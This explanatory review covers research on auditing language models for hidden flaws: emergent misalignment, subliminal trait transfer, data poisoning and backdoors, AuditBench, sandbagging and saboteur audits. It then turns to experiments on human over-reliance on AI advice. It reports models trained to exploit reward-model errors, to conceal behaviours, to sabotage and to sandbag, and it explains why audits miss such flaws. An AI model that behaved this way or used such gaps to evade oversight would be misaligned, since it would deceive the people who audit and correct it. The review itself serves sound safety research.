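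Models gave misaligned answers more often when they had to format their replies as Python code, even models that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues also produced versions with a backdoor, in which the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. In one set of experiments the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it markedly. But a developer has to notice the problem before fixing it, and stopping the training early does not look like a solution.

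Researchers disagree about the explanation. Betley and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They compared the original model's internal signals for each test question with the average of its signals for the training examples. The closer the two were, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always rose as distance fell. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. If the pattern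 holds more widely, developers could test the questions nearest to their training data first, although a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reviewer could spot the bad code in the training examples that produced emergent misalignment, but would see nothing wrong with the training data in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same original model, on the lists. Before this training the model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time, and afterwards more than 60 per cent. Lists from a teacher without the instruction produced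 no such change. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

A teacher model can pass on harmful traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code as the teacher, and deleted 34 numbers with sinister or emotional associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. About 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed solutions that were wrong or showed any sign of misalignment. The student's misalignment rate was about 8 per cent, against less than 1 per cent for the comparison students.

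The lists do not seem to contain a message that any model could read. Putting them in a prompt, without training on them, had no effect. Training on them also usually had no effect when the teacher and student came from different original models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A model with two weights can show why the starting point matters. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights of 0. The input (0, 1) stands for a question about animals and (1, 1) for a list of numbers. Training raises the teacher's *w*₂ to 1, so its output for the animal question rises from 0 to 1. The student learns to copy the teacher's output for the number list, which is also 1. The student outputs 0, so the slope of its squared error with respect to each weight is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope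 raises both weights to 0.2. The student's output for the animal question is then 0.2, although it trained only on the number list.

If the student instead starts at (3, 0), it also outputs 0 for the animal question, but it outputs 3 for the number list. Training lowers both weights by 0.4 to bring the number-list output closer to the teacher's 1. This changes the student's output for the animal question to −0.4, which is further from the teacher's output.

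Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for any neural network. If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small step of training, then a small step of imitation on any data moves the student towards the teacher. The exception is the rare case where the two steps are exactly at right angles, when the student moves neither towards the teacher nor away from it. Only experiments can measure how strong the trait will be after full training, because the theorem covers only one small step.

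The effect is less consistent in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models, but it varied from animal to animal and was sometimes absent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated subliminal learning in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

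Flaws can also enter a model through deliberately poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report research in which a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

### An audit by four teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a blind test of whether four teams of researchers could find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. For the test, Anthropic invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that included chocolate. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in imitation of human judgement. Anthropic taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had acquired a general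 tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. Further training stopped it from revealing this tendency.

The four teams knew only that something was wrong with the model. Their access varied, and their success depended on whether they could search a representative sample of the training data. The three teams that could do so identified the hidden objective and the list of errors, while the fourth failed.

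The teams catalogued odd answers, such as chocolate in a recipe for sushi. They also asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening words of its private reasoning, its continuation sometimes mentioned a need to avoid the subject of reward models. The breakthrough came when they found the small part of the training data that described the errors, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it directly.

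The fastest team succeeded with one researcher working for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then examined the sparse-autoencoder features the sentence activated until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

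The sparse autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for texts similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returned only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and points out that a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

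### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and people who know the answer cannot repeat a blind test. Anthropic therefore also built programs to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, enough to compare auditing tools systematically.

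Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the subject or the user. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic but ordinary feedback to everyone else.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. They fine-tuned one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained copies of each version not to reveal the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method gave the model examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did.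 This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all. They report that the document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts before the concealment training and about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with its target and give the target standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. Seven of these tools needed only black-box access and five needed white-box access. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the auditor had to submit up to ten guesses, and a classifier decided whether any of them described the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

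| Extra tool | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
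| Reports from Petri, a program that tests models in long conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal signals towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

(The original announcement gave about 37 per cent for chat alone.) The three successful tools use a second language model to generate a varied set of prompts, run them all and return the results. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than chat.

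The averages combine targets of very different difficulty. Across all configurations, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group, trained on documents and with the milder concealment, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

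White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. They could still help greatly with individual behaviours. In the easiest group, the auditor identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 by pointing the auditor towards AI governance. A tool that translates internal signals into sentences raised it to 14, while two black-box tools raised it to 15.

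An auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools, so this does not contradict the claim of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend on how the flaw got into the model. Having the models continue raw text exposed 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group, probably because those models had learned from documents and could be led to write similar ones. A flaw with a different origin might not show up this way.

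The scoring is also lenient, because an auditor who makes ten guesses succeeds if one is right. A hospital that received a list of ten possible defects in a system it wanted to buy would still have to find out which was real.

### When an auditor has evidence and misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool by itself, checking only whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and identify three reasons for it.

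Although the text-continuation tool was a good one, the auditor never tried it in two thirds of the audits where it was available without automatic prompts. When the auditor could choose the first words of an answer, it often picked words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also distracted auditors from questions that would have worked. Auditors who could only chat with the target found its hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but those who also had Petri's reports found it in only 37. Auditors who read the reports put about a third as many questions of their own to the target, and half of them used some of those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Another technique, adjusting a model's signals towards honesty, often made the model admit to faults it did not have.

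Finally, auditors sometimes had the evidence but did not think of the right hypothesis. When given impossible programming problems, one model wrote code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed auditors a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but they then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this plainly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

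Part of the gap may be due to the auditor in these experiments, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to depend less on how a tool presents its results. A human can also close the gap. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report identified only one saboteur. Its notes on single conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they did, so this was an easy case.

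### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look at what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with outputs alone. They give both versions the same ordinary text and record the score that each assigns to every possible next token *v* after a context **x**. The difference is

Δᵛ(**x**) = (score after fine-tuning) − (score before).

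Suppose that, after the words "the train leaves at", fine-tuning raises a model's score for "noon" from 8 to 8.1 and its score for "cake" from 1 to 3. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model is likely to write "cake", so a tester who reads their answers will not notice the change. Subtracting the scores reveals it, because "cake" rose by 2 and "noon" by only 0.1. The method repeats this subtraction over many passages and lists the tokens that appear most often among the largest increases. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the list contains words for cakes and cooking.

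This method needs only grey-box access, meaning access to the scores behind the model's outputs. On models with many implanted biases, a single pass over ordinary text produced words related to roughly a third of the biases. An auditor would have to find the rest some other way, and would still have to work out the behaviour behind the words.

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction in the change to the weights, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates a new behaviour there. On AuditBench, this substantially improved results for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. A second method in the paper, which compares output scores, did about as well. It can work without the earlier version by comparing the model with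 and without added safety instructions.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, internal signals and outputs on the same set of backdoored models, and no single method caught every backdoor. As a check that earlier work had lacked, they also trained a harmless twin of each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the twins, so in those cases the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

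### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Every model in AuditBench has an implanted flaw, so the benchmark cannot show how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. In the first round, the auditors missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They did better when they were allowed to retrain the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

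False alarms matter most when real tampering is rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose that somebody has tampered with 1 per cent of models, and that an audit catches half of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of tampering is 50/545, or about 9 per cent. After a clean result it is 50/9,455, or about 0.5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

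P(tampered | alarm) = (0.5 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092.

A buyer who rejected every flagged model would reject about ten sound models for each tampered one, and would still only halve the risk of buying a tampered model. Which error matters more depends on the use. For a bank's payment system, missing a tampered model is worse, because the bank can easily choose another supplier but may not survive a backdoor.

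Improving an audit's catch rate can do less to make its alarms reliable than reducing its false alarms. An audit that caught every tampered model but still flagged 5 per cent of sound ones would raise the probability that a flagged model had been tampered with to only 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.5 per cent, with the catch rate still at half, would raise it to 50 per cent. With the original error rates, a second alarm would also raise it to 50 per cent, provided that it came from an independent audit and not from repeating the first with the same tool.

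One of the most successful recent tools has this weakness. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such models describe their own behaviour when asked. They report that the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues now give a figure of 58 per cent for continuing raw text, which would make the lead very small.

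The add-on also produces many false reports. It tends to describe the behaviours it was trained on even when attached to a model that has none of them. Something like sandbagging appeared in 33 per cent of its answers about the sandbagging models from the UK test, and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about comparable models that did not sandbag. One such answer is therefore about twice as likely to come from a sandbagging model. If the suspected chance of sandbagging were 1 per cent, the answer would raise it to about 2 per cent, which is a reason to investigate further but a poor reason to reject the model.

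### From planted flaws to natural ones

The rates in such a calculation have to come from experiments with planted flaws, the only kind that researchers can count reliably. When auditors miss a planted flaw, researchers know that they missed it. Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural flaws, so researchers can't calculate what share of them auditors catch.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find in one respect, because researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues report an argument by Minder and others that this leaves unrealistically clear traces, which fade when ordinary data is mixed in. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws developed more diffusely.

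Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on two of the AuditBench behaviours. The add-on reported a behaviour 22 to 26 per cent of the time when the behaviour entered the model after the add-on was trained, and 8 to 10 per cent of the time when it had been part of the model from the start. Comparing a model with an earlier version has a similar limit, because a flaw present in both versions does not show up as a difference.

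In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train many of these models to conceal what they do. A shortcut that arose by accident is hidden only by the model's opacity. Taylor and colleagues note that a sandbagging model that reasoned its way to a low score might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the models they trained to sandbag did not.

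A model trained to have a flaw may also show it only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only seven passed. An auditor who misses a behaviour that hardly ever appears has made only a small mistake. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their larger models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original model.

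A catch rate on planted flaws should not be used directly in calculations about natural ones. If the audit in the example caught only 10 per cent of real tampering, a clean result would lower the probability from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit. Comparisons between tools carry over somewhat better, but even the ranking changed with how the flaw got into the model. A buyer has good reason not to depend on a tool that fails on a range of planted flaws, but success shows mainly that the tool can find flaws of that sort.

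Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

### Protecting the training process

Audits of finished models miss so much, and a universal test for backdoors is mathematically impossible, so several researchers want to protect the process that produces the weights. Cloud and colleagues conclude from subliminal learning that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data come from as well as how the models behave. Banerjee and Aarne describe what this could involve.

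The simplest measure protects a finished model from replacement. The developer records the approved model's hash, a short code computed from its file that changes if even one weight changes. Anyone running the model can recompute the hash at intervals to check that nobody has swapped the weights. Banerjee and Aarne add that several people should have to approve each release, so that one insider or one stolen password is not enough to release a model. A matching hash confirms that the model is the approved one, but does not show that the approved model was sound.

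During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The developer could save the weights at each step, along with the data and random numbers used, so that an outsider could repeat part of the run and check whether the weights match. Storage is the main obstacle. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Training runs are also not exactly repeatable at present, so an auditor who got slightly different weights could not tell whether tampering or chance caused the difference. Banerjee and Aarne consider both problems unsolved.

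Training data is easier to protect, because it can stay fixed. They propose:

- storage that allows nobody to overwrite a file, with copies in several places and regular checks of their hashes;
- a log of every filter and change applied to the data;
- a record of where and when each text was collected and, for text written by a model, which model wrote it;
- deliberate insertion of known bad samples, to check that the filters still catch them.

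Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student models sharing an origin, so a developer with a record of which model wrote each text would know which data to treat with most suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method that detects subliminal traits by examining the data itself.

Rare events are a problem for filters, as they are for audits. If a large model trains on 100 trillion tokens, a filter that wrongly discards 1 per cent of good text would throw away a trillion, while even an extremely accurate filter could let through enough poisoned text to affect the model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat filtering as one layer of defence, alongside audits at each stage of training and monitoring of the model in use. They also suggest that governments buy from more than one developer and use the models to check each other's work.

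These are proposals, and Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of them would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. They also target tampering. The fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment would have passed every approval and hash check, because the people who ran it had permission and nobody altered the files. Good records would still let an auditor trace a strange behaviour to the training examples behind it, as three of the teams in Anthropic's test did.

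## Experiments on when people rely on a model

Even after careful auditing, someone often has to decide, case by case, whether to act on a model's output. A doctor may overrule a suggested diagnosis, and a clerk may release a payment a fraud detector has flagged. Developers offer explanations partly to help such people catch the model's mistakes. Experiments can test whether explanations help, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

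### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person relies appropriately on a model by following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the usual names for the two ways to fail:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

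One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, a tendency to defer to advice because it comes from an automated system. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites an experiment on risky decisions in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it, even when it conflicted with other information they had. In another experiment, with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely.

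The share of correct decisions does not show whether people are relying appropriately. Suppose that a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, and that adding an explanation makes people follow it more often:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 |
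| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 12 |

Accuracy rises by six points, yet people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. In general, if the model is right in a share *q* of cases, people follow right advice at a rate *f* and reject wrong advice at a rate *r*, then

accuracy = *q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

If an explanation makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, more often by *d*, then *f* rises by *d*, *r* falls by *d*, and accuracy changes by *d* × (2*q* − 1). Accuracy therefore rises whenever the model is right more than half the time. In the example, it rises by 0.1 × 0.6, or six percentage points. An explanation can thus improve accuracy without helping people distinguish right advice from wrong.

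*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reports a very similar result from an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on cases chosen so that it was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw written explanations, its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or all of these. Participants who saw everything were more accurate than those who saw only the verdict (66.9 per cent against 61.8), but they also accepted wrong advice in a larger share of all decisions (16.1 per cent against 14.1).

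Most of that gain came from following the model more often. People who saw the barest display followed 64.9 per cent of the advice. If they had picked that share at random, they would have been right 57.5 per cent of the time. People who saw the fullest display followed 74.1 per cent, which would have made them right 62.1 per cent of the time if picked at random. So 4.6 of the 5.1 points would have appeared even if nobody could tell good advice from bad. People who followed all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than either group was, but would have caught none of the model's mistakes.

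The separate verdicts were meant to warn people when the photographs and specifications led to different verdicts. People mostly ignored disagreement and took agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

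Agreement with a model is also poor evidence of its influence, since the person might have reached the same answer alone. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore had people answer before they saw the advice and again afterwards. For numerical answers, researchers can then calculate the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moved towards the model's answer divided by the distance between that answer and their first one. Someone who first values a flat at $600,000, sees the model's estimate of $800,000 and settles on $750,000 has moved $150,000 out of a possible $200,000, so the weight is 0.75.

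### Early experiments on explanations and visible workings

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the model was more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone spotted them 87 per cent of the time. When the model is that much better, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will look helpful.

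Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For logic questions, it was a short written argument. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, and participants needed to get more than 90 per cent right to earn the main bonus, so nobody could earn it by copying the model.

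On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was better than the model's own score. When the model's display also highlighted the words that supported its answer, they scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing the answer and confidence alone. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

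For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the model's obvious mistakes and became warier.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of showing people a model's workings, rather than an explanation added afterwards. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for all groups.

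People who saw the two-factor model's weights guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which made the model's price far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not. On a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who had one.

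The later experiments suggest that the visible weights distracted people from the odd layout. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

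These results are evidence against Rudin's expectation that judges given three printed rules would immediately notice what the rules leave out. Judges may do better than the online participants, because they know more about crime than the participants knew about Manhattan property. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also did not test the use of interpretable models that Rudin found most valuable, where specialists study a model at length and correct its data. But a person with a queue of cases will not necessarily catch a model's mistakes just because the model is simple enough to read.

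### What the combined results show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better in the experiment, the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

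This loss turned into a gain when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), and it grew when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both results with the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

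Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Choosing between options led to performance losses, while creating something, such as a text or an image, led to a small gain that could have been due to chance. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger analysis by the same researchers, limited to generative AI and carried out mostly by AI agents that find and read the papers. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. A model from a different company checked a sample of 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes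 the agents had extracted.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. It also would not show that people had become better at spotting mistakes. Gains were largest where the AI performed better than the people, and there an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people more likely to follow the AI. Having people and AI handle different parts of a job was associated with better results on both comparisons.

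As models improve, fewer tasks will meet the condition under which people helped most. That could justify automating a decision, but only if average accuracy is what matters. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, which would barely change a pooled average.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested what readers learn from these justifications. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one.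 Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

With the models' normal explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but people who saw only the text did not receive it.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

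Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's own probability, with unsure wording for low probabilities and confident wording for high ones. With these responses, people estimated noticeably more accurately whether the model was right, but their final answers to the questions did not become noticeably more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and a warning is of limited use to people who have no better answer and nobody else to ask. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

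The models in that experiment are now old, but newer work has found the same basic effect. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot. When the answers came with explanations, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong.

People may misjudge their own performance as well as the model's. Koch describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model raised people's scores on law-school logic questions by about 3 points, but the participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

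### When stated trust and reliance differ

People's answers about how far they trust a model are a poor guide to what they do, although asking them is simpler than setting up hundreds of decisions with known answers. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the two-factor model with visible weights than in the eight-factor model with hidden ones, yet they followed both equally closely.

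People can also rely heavily on a system they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, because they could ask it privately, at any hour, without fear of looking foolish. One student who called it "terrible at math" relied on it anyway when stuck at two in the morning. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the interviews suggest that a warning about errors may lower students' trust without changing their habits. Surveys about trust in AI are therefore a weak measure of how much people rely on it.

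### Designs that helped people catch mistakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them often takes as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an argument about it might as well answer the question unaided, and many people will instead accept the model's answer without checking it or working out their own.

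Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance for easy mazes. They did for harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when people were paid more for correct answers. The researchers conclude that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort.

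Workers may have little reason to check a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose that each undetected mistake costs a worker £10, and that a check always finds the mistake but takes £1 worth of effort. If the model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, a check saves £2 on average and is worth making. If it is wrong in 1 per cent, a check saves only 10 pence on average, which is less than the effort is worth. A worker who weighs only these costs will stop checking a very reliable model, and a rare shortcut or backdoor will then go unnoticed. If a mistake harms a patient or an applicant instead of the worker, the worker has even less reason to check. An employer can change this by making checks easier or by rewarding them.

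Links to sources can make answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources, and somewhat more on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Sources and contradictions help a reader judge an answer without revealing how the model works, so they can be useful even when the explanation misdescribes the model's reasoning.

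It can also help people to see where a model's reasoning differs from their own. Koch reports research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations that showed these differences improved people's judgement of their own knowledge and their decisions about what to delegate. The apartment experiments are consistent with this, since people who have made their own estimate can compare it with the model's. In the used-car experiment, however, the disagreement was between two of the model's own verdicts, and participants had no obvious way to decide which was right.

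Some designs reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate, which made people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people accept more right advice but also abandon more of their own correct answers. Which design is better depends on how much harm each error does. A radiologist might accept many needless second looks to avoid missing one tumour, but an online shop would not recheck that many customer emails to avoid misfiling one.

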